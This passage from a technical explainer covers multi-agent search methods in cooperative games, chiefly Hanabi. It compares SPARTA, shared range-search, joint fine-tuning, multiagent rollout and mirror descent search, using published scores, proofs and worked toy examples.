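| 5 | 24.08 | 24.52 (215 seconds per game) | 24.48 (47 seconds) |
| 6 | 24.57 | 24.82 (1,747 seconds) | 24.76 (42 seconds) |
| 7 | 23.67 | out of memory | 24.26 (58 seconds) |

Across three blueprints of different strength, 16-move rollouts kept 91% of SPARTA's gain on average and ran 4.6 times as fast. Single-move rollouts kept 55% and ran 35.8 times as fast. On a larger and stronger blueprint, single-move rollouts gained only 0.01 points, within the margin of error.

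The theorem doesn't cover Learned Belief Search, since that method's beliefs are approximate. Alice's deviations also lead to positions that are rare in the blueprint games used to train the network, so searching may make her beliefs less accurate even if Bob does exactly what she expects. SPARTA avoids this problem by recalculating the belief in every position.

The average score fell from 24.48 to 24.42 when the search simulated every game to the end instead of stopping after 16 moves, which may be a sign of this problem, since full rollouts should give better estimates. Hu and colleagues suspect that full rollouts draw the agent toward unfamiliar positions, where both its beliefs and its estimates are worse. Consistent with this, the belief network failed completely in 0.1% of games with full rollouts, compared with 0.0083% with shorter ones. Learned beliefs still have an advantage with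 human partners, who seldom follow any assumed policy exactly, and Hu and colleagues call such beliefs critical in those cases.

Later results with learned beliefs confirm that a single searcher helps. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built a Hanabi program on the same design as their Stratego player. Over 10,000 games, one searcher raised its average score from 24.454 to 24.614 with two players and from 23.485 to 24.008 with five. When both players searched, the two-player average was 24.654, which they report as a new record. But Hu and colleagues had already reached 24.66 in 2021 with a single SPARTA searcher on their strongest blueprint. The two scores are equal within the margin of error, so one searcher with a good blueprint can still match the best published two-player result.

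### Why search around a fixed partner can get stuck

The theorem sets a lower limit on the team's score, but a team can meet that limit and still score far below what it could achieve. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) note in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* that SPARTA can fail even in small games. One of their six test games, a very reduced form of Hanabi, shows how this can happen.

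Alice and Bob each receive one of two cards at random and see only their own. Alice chooses A, B or C. Bob sees her choice and answers with a, b or c.

| Alice's choice | Bob's answer | Points for the team |
|---|---|---|
| B | b | 8 |
| B | a or c | 4 |
| A or C | b | 0 |
| A or C | a or c | 10 or 0, depending on both cards |

Under the best policy, Alice chooses C with her first card and A with her second, so Bob knows which card she has and can always give the answer worth 10 points. Suppose instead that under the blueprint Alice always chooses B and Bob always answers b, whatever she does. The team then gets 8 points every time.

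If Alice searches, she finds that A and C earn nothing, because Bob would still answer b. If Bob searches, he only sees B, and any answer other than b would lose 4 points. Neither has a reason to deviate, so the team stays at 8 however many rollouts they run. They can reach 10 only if Alice starts signaling and Bob starts reading the signal at the same time.

A small change to the blueprint would let Alice's search succeed. If Bob responded to C as though it meant her first card, she would find that C earns 10 points with that card and start using it. Whether her search succeeds therefore depends on how Bob responds to signals that nobody currently sends. In a trained policy, those responses may be largely accidental because training seldom tests them.

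The same argument applies to any blueprint that is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can raise the expected score by changing only their own policy. A single searcher changes only her own policy, so she cannot raise the score, and by the theorem she won't lower it either with enough rollouts. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues point out that even improving each player in turn, while holding the others fixed, can end at an equilibrium arbitrarily far from the best joint policy.

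Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, compare this to a shared language. Once two people have settled on one, neither gains by switching alone, even if the other person knows the new language better. They tested the idea in a game where one player sees a number and sends it to a partner as a fixed-length sequence of binary signals. A perfect code always exists. But if two numbers share a sequence and another sequence is unused, the sender gains nothing by using the spare one until the receiver understands it, and the receiver gains nothing by giving it a meaning until the sender uses it. With five to seven signals, a method that improves one player at a time averaged 0.85 out of 1. Changing both players' policies together raised the average to 1.00.

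The researchers found a similar pattern in bridge bidding, where partners describe their hands through their bids. They used search to improve an already trained agent and played it against ten independently trained opponents. Further training without search gave an advantage of 0.27 points per deal on a standard bridge scale. Searching over one partner's bids gave 0.37, and searching over both partners' bids together gave 0.66 at best. Each figure has an error of just over 0.1, so only the advantage of joint search is reasonably clear.

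In Hanabi, a single searcher seems to miss less. Fickinger and colleagues tested a harder two-player version with two hint tokens instead of eight. Their blueprint averaged 22.99, one SPARTA searcher raised this to 23.60, and a method that searches over both players' moves together reached 23.76. Some of that 0.16-point difference probably comes from letting the second player deviate too, so the moves that work only if both partners change at once may be worth even less.

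## How can partners search together, and when must they fall back on the blueprint?

Bob misreads a searching partner because he interprets her moves with the wrong policy. Multi-agent SPARTA, the second search method of Lerer and colleagues, lets him calculate the policy she is actually using. Before play, the agents agree on the blueprint, every detail of the search procedure, and a random seed, which is a number that fixes a program's pseudo-random draws. With the same seed and inputs, Bob's computer draws the same sample hands as Alice's and computes the same averages. He can therefore work out the policy her search would have chosen and use it in Bayes' rule. In the earlier hint example, knowing her policy raises the average from −0.125 to 0.625 points when Alice deviates.

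### Range-search

Bob can't simply rerun Alice's search, because she based it on his cards and he can't see them. He has to rerun it for every hand she might have been looking at. Lerer and colleagues call this range-search, and it has three steps:

1. Bob lists every hand he could be holding, as far as common knowledge allows.
2. For each hand on the list, he works out what Alice would believe about her own cards if she saw it. He then runs her search from that belief with the agreed seed.
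3. He deletes the hands for which the search picks a different move from the one Alice made.

The list has to include some hands that Bob knows he doesn't hold. Suppose Alice holds the red 5. Bob can see it, and the deck has only one, so he knows it isn't in his own hand. But Alice can't see her own cards, so she doesn't know that he has ruled it out. If he removed every hand containing the red 5 from the shared list, the two players would be working from different lists.

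Alice runs range-search too, even though she can see Bob's hand and knows which move she chose for it. If Bob searches on the next turn, he draws possible hands for himself from his belief, which depends on the hands he deleted after Alice's move. Those deletions depend on what Alice would have done if he had held other cards. To interpret his move, Alice has to simulate his search, so she needs to know which hands he deleted, and she can't work that out from her choice for his real hand alone.

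The idea comes from control theory. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) showed that a team whose members share some of their information faces the same problem as a single imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees only what is common knowledge and gives each member a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to everything that member might privately observe. Since every member has the coordinator's information, each can work out the prescriptions alone.

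In their small example, two controllers each see one shared bit and one private bit, then choose between two actions. Each controller has 16 possible strategies, so a search over all pairs must compare 256. The coordinator can instead solve a separate problem for each value of the shared bit. Each problem has 16 pairs of prescriptions, so the coordinator compares 32 pairs in total.

Range-search calculates a prescription for Alice, which is a move for every hand she might see. SPARTA picks the move for each hand separately, assuming that everyone follows the blueprint afterwards. It doesn't look for the best prescription as a whole because, with about 20 legal moves and close to 10 million hands, there would be around 20 to the power of 10 million prescriptions to compare.

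Replicated search also has a precedent outside Hanabi. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Zhang, Miehling and Başar, 2019) considered a team of programs that defend a computer network and learn about each other's actions and observations only after a delay. Each defender builds its own search tree from the common information, and a shared random number generator keeps the trees identical without any messages. The method needs no blueprint and provably converges to the team's best joint policy. But its tree branches over whole prescriptions, so it could not handle a game the size of Hanabi.

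### The maximum range

At the start of a two-player game, Alice could be looking at any of nearly 10 million hands. A single searcher with SmartBot uses about 150,000 rollouts per game, or about 5,000 per move if she makes 30 moves. To interpret one move by repeating a search of that size for 10 million hands would take 50 billion rollouts.

Lerer and colleagues therefore add a fallback. The agents agree in advance on a maximum range, the largest number of hands they will search. If the list for Alice's move is longer than that, she plays the blueprint move. Otherwise, she searches and both players run range-search.

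The length of the list is common knowledge because it depends on the hints, the played and discarded cards, the past moves and the results of earlier range-searches, which both players calculate in the same way. Bob therefore always knows which policy produced Alice's move. When she has fallen back on the blueprint, he only needs to look up one blueprint move for each hand, which takes far less computation than thousands of rollouts.

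A private trigger for search would not work. Suppose Alice searched whenever a move looked difficult to her or her computer had time to spare. Bob would see her move but not know whether it came from the blueprint or from search. If he guessed wrong, he might rule out the hand he actually holds. If he allowed for both possibilities, he would learn less from every move, even those that followed the blueprint.

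The hint example gives an idea of how much the team loses when Bob can't tell which turns Alice searched. Suppose she searches on half of her turns. If Bob can tell which, he gambles after her blueprint hints and just plays the card after her searched ones, and the team averages 0.8125 points. If he knows only how often she searches, he knows only that the card is playable with probability 0.8 after a hint. That is too low to justify gambling, so he never does, and the average falls to 0.5625.

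A fallback can depend on private information as long as the partner can simulate it. For instance, whether a move clears the deviation threshold depends on Bob's cards, which he can't see. This isn't a problem in multi-agent SPARTA, because range-search applies the same threshold to every hand Bob might hold as Alice applied to his real one. But the maximum range determines whether Bob runs range-search at all, so he must be able to check it without running the search.

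### Retrospective belief updates

With this rule alone, the players could rarely search early in the game, when the list is longest. Lerer and colleagues solve this by letting Alice search first and having both players interpret her move later, once they have enough information to shorten the list.

In the paper's example, Alice makes the first move of the game and could be seeing any of nearly 10 million hands. She searches anyway and gives Bob a hint. The hint's literal content is public and might rule out all but 100,000 of those hands. The players can then run range-search for her move on only those 100,000.

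Reductions of this size are ordinary in Hanabi. If a colour hint touches two of Bob's five cards, each of the two can have any of five ranks, and each of the other three can be any of the 20 kinds of card in other colours. That leaves at most 5² × 20³ = 200,000 hands. If Alice later gives a rank hint that touches the same two cards, she identifies both. The other three can't have that colour or that rank, so each has 16 possibilities, and at most 16³ = 4,096 hands remain. The largest maximum range that Lerer and colleagues tested was 10,000, so at that setting the players would have to wait for the second hint before interpreting the first.

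While they wait, both players keep a queue of searched moves they have not yet interpreted, oldest first. Each new piece of public information shortens the lists of hands for these moves. As soon as the oldest move's list is within the maximum range, both players run range-search on it. They delete the hands that don't fit the move from its list and from the lists for later moves, then go on to the next move in the queue.

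The queue also determines who may search. If it contains moves by Alice, she can keep searching, but Bob must play the blueprint because he doesn't yet know what her moves imply about his hand. Once the queue is empty, whoever moves next may search. At least one player can therefore search at any time, and both always know who can.

Bob doesn't need an exact belief to play the blueprint, so the team uses single-agent search until the queue clears. With a maximum range of zero, the queue never clears, and the method is single-agent SPARTA for the whole game. The theorem from the previous section also covers multi-agent search, with and without retrospective updates.

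### What the second searcher adds

Lerer and colleagues varied the maximum range with SmartBot as the blueprint.

| Maximum range | Share of moves searched | Rollouts per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 150,000 | 24.21 |
| 80 | 56.2% | 3 million | 24.30 |
| 400 | 65.1% | 13 million | 24.40 |
| 2,000 | 77.2% | 52 million | 24.46 |
| 10,000 | 86.0% | 180 million | 24.48 |

When both players searched independently, no setting beat a single searcher. With shared search, every increase in the maximum range raised the average score, and the largest setting added 0.27 points. Both experiments used the same blueprint, so the improvement is good evidence that corrupted beliefs made the second independent searcher useless.

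Gaining the extra points with a maximum range of 10,000 takes 1,200 times as many rollouts as single-agent search. A maximum of 400 gives 70% of those points with 7% of the rollouts. Raising the maximum from 2,000 to 10,000 more than triples the rollouts and adds 0.02 points, which could be chance. Processor time rises less, from about 2 core-hours per game for one searcher to about 90 for shared search with a maximum of 10,000.

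With the maximum range set to 2,000, Lerer and colleagues also compared three blueprints.

| Blueprint | Average, one searcher | Average, shared search | Perfect games, one searcher | Perfect games, shared search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 24.21 | 24.46 | 59.1% | 64.8% |
| DQN | 24.30 | 24.49 | 63.5% | 67.7% |
| SAD | 24.53 | 24.61 | 71.1% | 75.5% |

With SAD, shared search scored 24.61 points, a record for two-player Hanabi at the time. It added only 0.08 points, but scores were already so close to the maximum that this raised the share of perfect games by 4.4 percentage points.

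Improving the blueprint raises scores more than adding a second searcher does. SAD with one searcher scored higher than SmartBot with shared search at any maximum range. Hu and colleagues later beat the shared-search record with a single searcher on a stronger blueprint. A team with limited computing power would therefore probably do better to train a stronger blueprint first and add shared search only when further training stops helping.

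Range-search becomes impractical as private information grows. In a three-player game, Alice sees ten cards, which allows up to 25¹⁰ (about 95 trillion) combinations. Lerer and colleagues reported only single-agent search for games with more than two players.

### Joint search by fine-tuning

Multi-agent SPARTA lets Bob interpret Alice's deviations correctly, but it doesn't help the two players find deviations that work only if both make them. Each search still assumes that everyone returns to the blueprint after the current move. In the reduced Hanabi game from the previous section, where Alice never signals and Bob never reads a signal, range-search would find no change that helps if only one player makes it, and the team would stay at 8 points out of 10.

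Checking every joint change one by one is infeasible. Even a plan for one move by Alice and one reply by Bob must specify which of about 20 actions Bob takes after each of Alice's roughly 20 possible moves. That makes 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, possible plans for Bob's reply.

Fickinger and colleagues avoid listing the plans by using their fine-tuning method, introduced earlier. The blueprint's network estimates Q for each possible action, and a single searcher trains it further in three steps:

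1. The agent draws possible hands from its belief and simulates the next few moves. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one.
2. Where a simulation stops, the agent adds the blueprint network's estimate of the points still to come.
3. It adjusts the network to predict these results better. It also mixes in games from the original training, which keeps the learning stable.

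What the network learns from one hand carries over to similar hands, so the agent doesn't need a separate search for each.

In the joint version, the search starts from the public belief, which contains only the probabilities that follow from common knowledge. In the three-card poker game in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), for example, the public belief after the first player checks consists of two distributions over the cards, one for each player, calculated by Bayes' rule from the strategies both are known to follow. In Hanabi, the search draws hands for both players from the public belief and trains their next moves together for 10,000 steps. A new kind of hint and the right response to it can therefore develop at the same time.

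If the new policy beats the blueprint by at least 0.035 points in fresh simulated games, both players use it for their next move. Otherwise both fall back on the blueprint. As in SPARTA, the fallback depends only on public information. Interpreting a move takes much less computation than in SPARTA, because Bob can use the new network to check which move it would have chosen for Alice with each possible hand, without running a separate search for each one.

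Fickinger and colleagues compared the methods on the same blueprint, in normal Hanabi and in the harder variant with two hint tokens. They chose SPARTA's maximum range so that shared search took about as long per game as joint fine-tuning.

| Method | Normal: average | Normal: perfect games | Two hint tokens: average | Two hint tokens: perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 24.23 | 63.2% | 22.99 | 17.5% |
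| SPARTA, one searcher | 24.57 | 73.9% | 23.60 | 25.9% |
| SPARTA, shared search | 24.61 | 75.5% | 23.67 | 26.9% |
| Fine-tuning, one searcher | 24.59 | 75.1% | 23.61 | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning, joint | 24.62 | 75.9% | 23.76 | 31.0% |

In normal Hanabi, all four search methods score within 0.05 points of one another, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03, so the results don't show which is best. With two hint tokens, joint fine-tuning leads shared SPARTA by 0.09 points, less than two standard errors of the difference. The gap in perfect games, 31.0% against 26.9%, is nearly three standard errors and is harder to attribute to chance.

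Fickinger and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning significantly outperforms SPARTA in the two-token game. With a single searcher, the two methods average 23.61 and 23.60, which doesn't support this conclusion. The advantage appears only when both players change together, so it probably comes from the joint changes rather than from fine-tuning itself. That would make sense in a game with few hints, where each hint has to communicate more.

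Joint fine-tuning took about 180 seconds per move, compared with 4 for single-agent SPARTA. It also loses its advantage when players hold more cards. Sokota and colleagues' paper on the update-equivalence framework lists results for the seven-card variant from the previous section, where shared SPARTA can't run. Fine-tuning there requires a learned belief network, and joint fine-tuning must also keep retraining that network during play to match the changing policy. Joint fine-tuning averaged 24.18 points at 310 seconds per move, and a single searcher using the same kind of retraining averaged the same score at 100 seconds per move.

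Sokota and colleagues explain that a search based on public beliefs must divide its effort among all the situations the public information allows, although the players are in only one of them. This is manageable in Texas hold 'em poker, where a player can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards. In a game with no public information, the search would have to solve the entire game.

### What shared search requires

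Bob's simulation can match Alice's search only if both use the same blueprint, program, seed, deviation threshold and maximum range, and measure the search budget in rollouts. If each searched for ten seconds instead, the faster computer would complete more rollouts and might choose a different move. A software update that reaches one robot in a factory before another would cause the same problem.

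If two moves have almost the same average, a small rounding difference can reverse their order, and Bob may then rule out the hand he actually holds.

Replicating a language model's reasoning is harder. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with the same prompts on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The models always output the most probable next token, so in theory each model's answers should have been identical across setups. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups, and the length of its answer to a given question had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens on average.

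A similar-sized model that doesn't reason at length varied by only 1.7 percentage points and 211 tokens. The cause is rounding, which can reverse the order of two almost equally likely tokens, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. With 32-bit calculations, the reasoning model no longer varied on this test, although Yuan and colleagues still found small differences on others.

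Exact replication is possible. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines Lab obtained 1,000 identical outputs from a small language model by making its calculations independent of the batch size, although this initially reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The model's input must also match. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing the seed doesn't make an AI agent repeat itself if its memory, the documents it retrieves or the responses from its tools have changed.

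A reproducible model still wouldn't be enough for range-search, because Bob would have to rerun Alice's reasoning for everything she might privately have seen. In Hanabi, that means at most 10 million hands, but the possibilities usually can't be listed for an agent that reads documents and messages.

Partners can sometimes share the result of a single search instead of each repeating it. Each player could in principle run the joint fine-tuning separately, but Fickinger and colleagues ran it once and gave both players the resulting policy, to keep the engineering simple. This reveals no hidden cards, because the search uses only public information. A company with a fleet of robots could likewise compute the new policy on one server and send it to all of them. The robots would then need a reliable connection and a public rule for what to do if it fails, since a robot that misses an update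 would otherwise misinterpret the others' actions.

Both approaches suit agents from one maker, because the maker can install the same software on all of them or distribute a new policy during operation. Strangers have neither an agreed search procedure to replicate nor a blueprint to fall back on.

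## Can agents search at the same time without simulating each other?

Shared SPARTA needs so many rollouts because Bob has to rerun Alice's search for every hand she might have been looking at. Agents can avoid this by taking turns, with each announcing its choice before the next one searches. Alternatively, they can all search independently but deviate only slightly from the blueprint.

### Taking turns

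Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called multiagent rollout for teams whose members act at the same moment, such as a group of repair robots. The agents have a fixed order, and at each time step they do the following:

1. The first agent runs rollouts for each of its actions. It assumes that the others take their blueprint actions now and that everyone follows the blueprint afterwards. It chooses the best action and announces it.
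2. The second agent does the same, but simulates the first agent's announced action instead of its blueprint action.
3. The remaining agents continue in this way, and then all of them act.

Suppose two agents each choose one of two tasks. Task 1 is worth 1.5 points, task 2 is worth 1, and a second agent on the same task adds nothing. Under the blueprint, both agents choose task 1 and the team earns 1.5. If both search at the same time, each expects the other to stay at task 1 and calculates that switching would raise the total to 2.5, so both switch and the team earns 1. If they search in turn, the first agent switches and tells the second, which calculates that the team will earn 2.5 if it stays and 1 if it follows, so it stays.

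Bertsekas proved that multiagent rollout never does worse than the blueprint on average, provided the agents estimate the values exactly. For two agents, let Q(*u*, *v*) be the team's expected score if they take actions *u* and *v* now and follow the blueprint afterwards. The blueprint actions are *b*₁ and *b*₂, and the agents choose *a*₁ and *a*₂. The first agent picked the best reply to *b*₂, and the second picked the best reply to *a*₁, so

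Q(*a*₁, *a*₂) ≥ Q(*a*₁, *b*₂) ≥ Q(*b*₁, *b*₂)

The same argument works for any number of agents, and induction extends it from one time step to the whole task.

Taking turns also saves a lot of computation. If ten agents have five actions each, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, joint actions to compare. Agents that choose in turn compare only 50 actions in total. They can also search for a good order at each step, which takes 55 rounds of comparison instead of 10.

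The method saves computation, but it can get stuck where a search over joint actions would not. In one of Bertsekas's examples, two agents, A and B, each choose 0 or 1. The team's penalty is 0 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 2 if they differ. If the blueprint has both choose 0, neither agent can improve the result alone, whichever goes first. The reduced Hanabi game that stayed at 8 points has the same problem. If the blueprint instead has A choose 1 and B choose 0, the result depends on the order. If A goes first, it switches to 0 and the penalty falls to 1, but if B goes first, it switches to 1 and the penalty falls to 0.

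Bertsekas suspects this rarely matters in practice, because blueprints are usually simple rules with plenty of room for improvement. The argument is weaker for a blueprint from long self-play, which may already be close to a point where no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

### Signaling policies

Waiting for every earlier agent to finish can take too long in a large team. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2021) therefore also describes autonomous rollout, in which all agents search in parallel. Each agent guesses what the agents before it in the order will choose, using a signaling policy that the team computes before the task begins and gives to every agent. Despite the policy's name, the agents send no signals under it during the task.

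If the signaling policy predicted the earlier choices perfectly, the agents would choose as they do when they take turns. The simplest signaling policy is the blueprint, but using it brings back the problem in the two-task example. The second agent then picks the best reply to *b*₁, so it knows only that Q(*b*₁, *a*₂) ≥ Q(*b*₁, *b*₂). This doesn't help it estimate Q(*a*₁, *a*₂), the score the team will get, so the guarantee no longer holds.

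The accuracy needed in the guesses depends on how much a clash lowers the team's score. In the two-task example, suppose the second agent guesses correctly with probability *p*. The team averages 1 + 1.5*p* points, which beats the blueprint's 1.5 if *p* is above one third. If a clash at task 2 left the team with −7.5 points instead of 1, *p* would have to be above 0.9.

Bertsekas also shows that search with blueprint signaling can fail completely on a problem that the blueprint solves. Two spiders start at the same point on a line, with a fly at each end, and under the blueprint each spider heads for the nearest fly. They travel together, which is slow, but they eventually catch both flies. When they search, each assumes that the other will take the nearer fly, so both set off for the farther one. Once they pass the middle, the fly behind them becomes the farther one, so they turn back, and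 they go back and forth forever without catching either fly. If they start at least one step apart, however, they split up correctly with any signaling policy. A team could therefore pass many tests before a starting position exposed the fault.

### Tests with repair robots and servers

*Multiagent Rollout and Policy Iteration for POMDP* (Bhattacharya, Badyal and colleagues, 2020) compares signaling policies in a simulated network of 32 locations that robots inspect and repair. Damage gets worse over time, and each robot sees only the damage at its own location. The robots pool their observations, so they all have the same belief about the network. Under the blueprint, a robot repairs its current location if it is damaged and otherwise moves toward the nearest damage. The table shows the average cost of damage over 1,000 random starts. The four-robot problem was easier because repaired locations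 stayed repaired, so its costs are not comparable with the others.

| Robots | Blueprint | Blueprint as signaling policy | Neural network as signaling policy | Choices shared with nearby robots | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,277 | 3,187 | 2,635 | 2,038 | 1,925 |
| 8 | 5,347 | 2,513 | 1,712 | 1,010 | 992 |
| 10 | 4,667 | 2,487 | 1,533 | 813 | 799 |

The neural network had learned to imitate robots that take turns. With ten robots, it kept 81% of the saving from taking turns, compared with 56% for blueprint signaling. With four robots, the figures were 47% and 7%. When robots started together and used the blueprint to predict one another, Bhattacharya and colleagues observed the same back-and-forth movement as in the spider example.

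Robots did almost as well when they announced their choices only to others within two steps on the network, and assumed that more distant robots followed the blueprint, as when they told everyone. This probably works for repairs because robots mostly get in each other's way when they are close together. The researchers warn that it could work poorly if distant groups had to coordinate. With four robots, they could also compare taking turns, which had a cost of 1,925, with a search over all joint actions, which had a cost of 1,879.

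They also tested two approaches for robots that lose contact with the server that pools their observations. The robots either followed the blueprint until the connection returned, or kept searching and assumed that their partners were following the blueprint. Each approach did better in three of six comparisons. When the server was available 80% of the time, the ten-robot team did slightly better by falling back on the blueprint, with a cost of 921 rather than 960. When it was available 40% of the time, the team did better by searching, with a cost of 1,265 rather than 1,399. Falling back takes less computation, but these results don't support always doing so when a wrong prediction only wastes a trip.

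In other settings, blueprint signaling can be worse than no search at all. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) studies services that run on many copies of a server so that they keep working if some copies fail. Each copy has an agent that decides when to restart it, based on uncertain failure alerts. Under the blueprint, the agent restarts its copy when it is more than 90% sure that the copy has failed. The service goes down if about half the copies are faulty or restarting at the same time.

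When downtime carried a small penalty, search lowered costs by similar amounts with either the blueprint or a trained network as the signaling policy. When Hammar and Li raised the penalty from 1.5 to 20, search with blueprint signaling did worse than the blueprint alone. With 70 copies, the average cost was 413.2 under the blueprint and 590.6 when the agents searched and used the blueprint to predict one another. A likely reason is that each agent considers only its own departure from the blueprint, while the service goes down because of what many agents do together. Search with the trained network as the signaling policy still had a lower cost than the blueprint.

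They then tried the methods on real servers with the higher penalty. With ten copies, the cost was 146 for taking turns, 173 for autonomous rollout and 209 for the blueprint. With 50 copies, taking turns was too slow to run, and autonomous rollout had the lowest cost. But the agents did nearly as well by following the trained network without search. Much of the benefit therefore came from starting with a better policy, as with CloneBot in Hanabi.

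### What taking turns leaves unsolved

Multiagent rollout requires every agent to know the current state, or at least to hold the same belief about it. This rules out Hanabi, where each player sees cards that the other doesn't. Bertsekas suggests that agents could use estimates of the state instead, but doesn't investigate this.

Announcing choices wouldn't help there either, since Bob already sees Alice's moves and lacks only the policy behind them.

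### Taking small steps

Sokota and colleagues address this problem in their paper on the update-equivalence framework. Their method, mirror descent search, lets every player search alone on every turn. A player draws hands from its belief and runs rollouts in the usual way, assuming that everyone else follows the blueprint. Instead of switching to the action with the highest estimate, it shifts some probability toward the better actions:

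π_new(*a*) = π(*a*) · exp(ηQ(*a*)) / Σ π(*a′*) · exp(ηQ(*a′*))

Here π(*a*) is the blueprint's probability for action *a* in the current situation, and Q(*a*) is the rollout estimate. The sum runs over all available actions. The step size η controls how far the policy moves from the blueprint. When η is zero, the player keeps the blueprint, and as η grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest estimate.

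The formula gives the policy with the highest value of

average Q under π_new − (1/η) · KL(π_new, π)

The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when they are identical, so it penalizes the player for leaving the blueprint, and a smaller η makes the penalty larger. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* used the same update for its Hanabi agent.

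The two-task example shows why small steps are safer. Suppose each agent now goes to task 2 with probability 0.1 under the blueprint, independently of the other, so the team averages 1.675 points. Each agent calculates that task 2 is worth 0.75 points more to the team than task 1, and both apply the formula at the same time.

| Step size η | Each agent's probability of task 2 | Team's average |
|---|---|---|
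| 0 | 0.10 | 1.675 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If both agents raise their probability by *d*, the average changes by 1.5*d* − 2.5*d*². The first term is the sum of the gains they calculated separately, and the second is the loss from changing together. Halving *d* halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter, so the average always improves if *d* is small enough.

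### The guarantee and its conditions

Sokota and colleagues proved that this holds in any game where all players receive the same reward. If every player applies the update in every situation, the team's expected score does not fall, and it rises whenever the update changes the policy. The theorem has three conditions:

- The blueprint gives every action some probability in every situation. The update multiplies the old probability, so an action that starts at zero stays there. A rule-based program like SmartBot, which always prescribes a single action, would never change.
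- The values Q are exact. Rollouts meet this condition only in the limit, as their number grows.
- The step size is small enough. The theorem doesn't say how small, and the answer depends on the game.

The theorem concerns a team that updates its whole policy at once, as in training. During a game, a player needs the new policy only for its current situation, and it can calculate that part on its own. Sokota and colleagues call a search method and a training method update-equivalent if, in every situation, the search produces the same action probabilities as one more training update of the blueprint. Players who search separately then act as though the whole team had made that update. None has to simulate another's search, because the update for each situation depends only on the blueprint and its values.

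### Why beliefs stay nearly right

Bob still interprets Alice's moves as if she followed the blueprint, so his beliefs are slightly wrong. The step size η limits the error. If Alice's estimates for her actions differ by at most *R* points, the update changes no probability by more than a factor of exp(η*R*). With η = 0.05 and *R* = 2, that is about 10%. The factors π(*a* | *h*) that Bob uses in Bayes' rule are therefore close to the true ones. These factors are also never zero, so he can't rule out the hand he actually holds.

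In the earlier hint example, Alice hinted at every dead card with a side benefit, so a hinted card was playable with probability only 2/3. If she hints at only a tenth of those dead cards, the probability is 0.95, still above the 5/6 that Bob needs for his gamble. If he also gambles after only a tenth of her hints, the team averages 0.55 points, compared with 0.5 under the blueprint and −0.125 when both players changed completely.

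### Results in Hanabi

Sokota and colleagues compared their method with searches based on public beliefs, in normal Hanabi and the seven-card variant. The blueprints differed across methods but scored almost the same, about 24.24 in the normal game and 23.66 in the variant.

| Method | Who searches | Normal: average | Normal: seconds per move | Seven cards: average | Seven cards: seconds per move |
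|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTA with learned beliefs | One player | 24.52 | 1 | 24.17 | 1 |
| Shared SPARTA | Both | 24.61 | 450 | cannot run | – |
| Joint fine-tuning | Both | 24.62 | 180 | 24.18 | 310 |
| Mirror descent search | Both | 24.62 | 2 | 24.28 | 2 |

In the normal game, mirror descent search performed as well as the methods based on public beliefs and took about a hundredth of the time. In the seven-card game, where public beliefs cover far more hands, it scored 0.10 points more than joint fine-tuning, a gap nearly three times its standard error.

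The comparison with a single SPARTA searcher is more informative about conventions, because both methods used the same blueprint and the same kind of learned belief. In the normal game, letting both players search in limited steps scored 0.10 points higher than using one searcher. When Hu and colleagues let both players search independently with learned beliefs and no limit on the step, the score was 0.14 points lower than with one searcher.

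The program that played these games doesn't quite fit the theorem. It used learned beliefs and a limited number of rollouts. It also always played the most probable action after the update, instead of sampling from the new probabilities. A tiny change in probability can then change the move, so the argument that beliefs stay nearly right no longer strictly applies.

What remains is a kind of deviation threshold. The program leaves the blueprint's favourite action *b* for another action *a* only if

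Q(*a*) − Q(*b*) > ln(π(*b*) / π(*a*)) / η

The tests used η = 20. With Q in points, *a* has to be better than *b* by about 0.12 points if *b* is ten times as likely under the blueprint, and by about 0.35 if *b* is a thousand times as likely. Two independent SPARTA searchers did best with a fixed threshold of 0.2. Mirror descent search instead requires a larger margin for moves that the blueprint almost never makes, which are also the kind that would mislead a partner most.

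The experiments support limiting the step size even in this form. In the seven-card game, the score rose with the step size and then fell, and the largest steps could do worse than the blueprint. Sokota and colleagues attribute this to the same drift in beliefs that hurts plain rollout search.

### What the agents have to share

| Method | Agreed beforehand | Shared while acting | Works with private information? |
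|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | Blueprint and order | The state or a common belief, and all earlier choices | No |
| Signaling policy | Blueprint, order and signaling policy | The state or a common belief | Not with the standard method |
| Small steps | Blueprint and a small step size | Nothing extra | Yes |
| Replicated search | Blueprint, program, seed and all search settings | Nothing extra | Yes, if the possibilities are few enough to check |

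Agents that take small steps need to agree on much less than agents that use replicated search. Alice and Bob can use different random seeds and different numbers of rollouts, and a rounding error that slightly changes one player's estimate doesn't invalidate the other's calculation. They still need the same blueprint, because each uses it to interpret the other's moves.

Agents that can communicate may still do better by taking turns. In the two-task example, identical agents that repeat the small update many times each end up going to task 2 with probability 0.4, where both tasks look equally good to each agent and the team averages 1.9 points. They can't determine from the update which one should switch. When they take turns, they need only one message to decide this, and the team earns 2.5 points.

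## What happens when the partner's conventions are only partly known?

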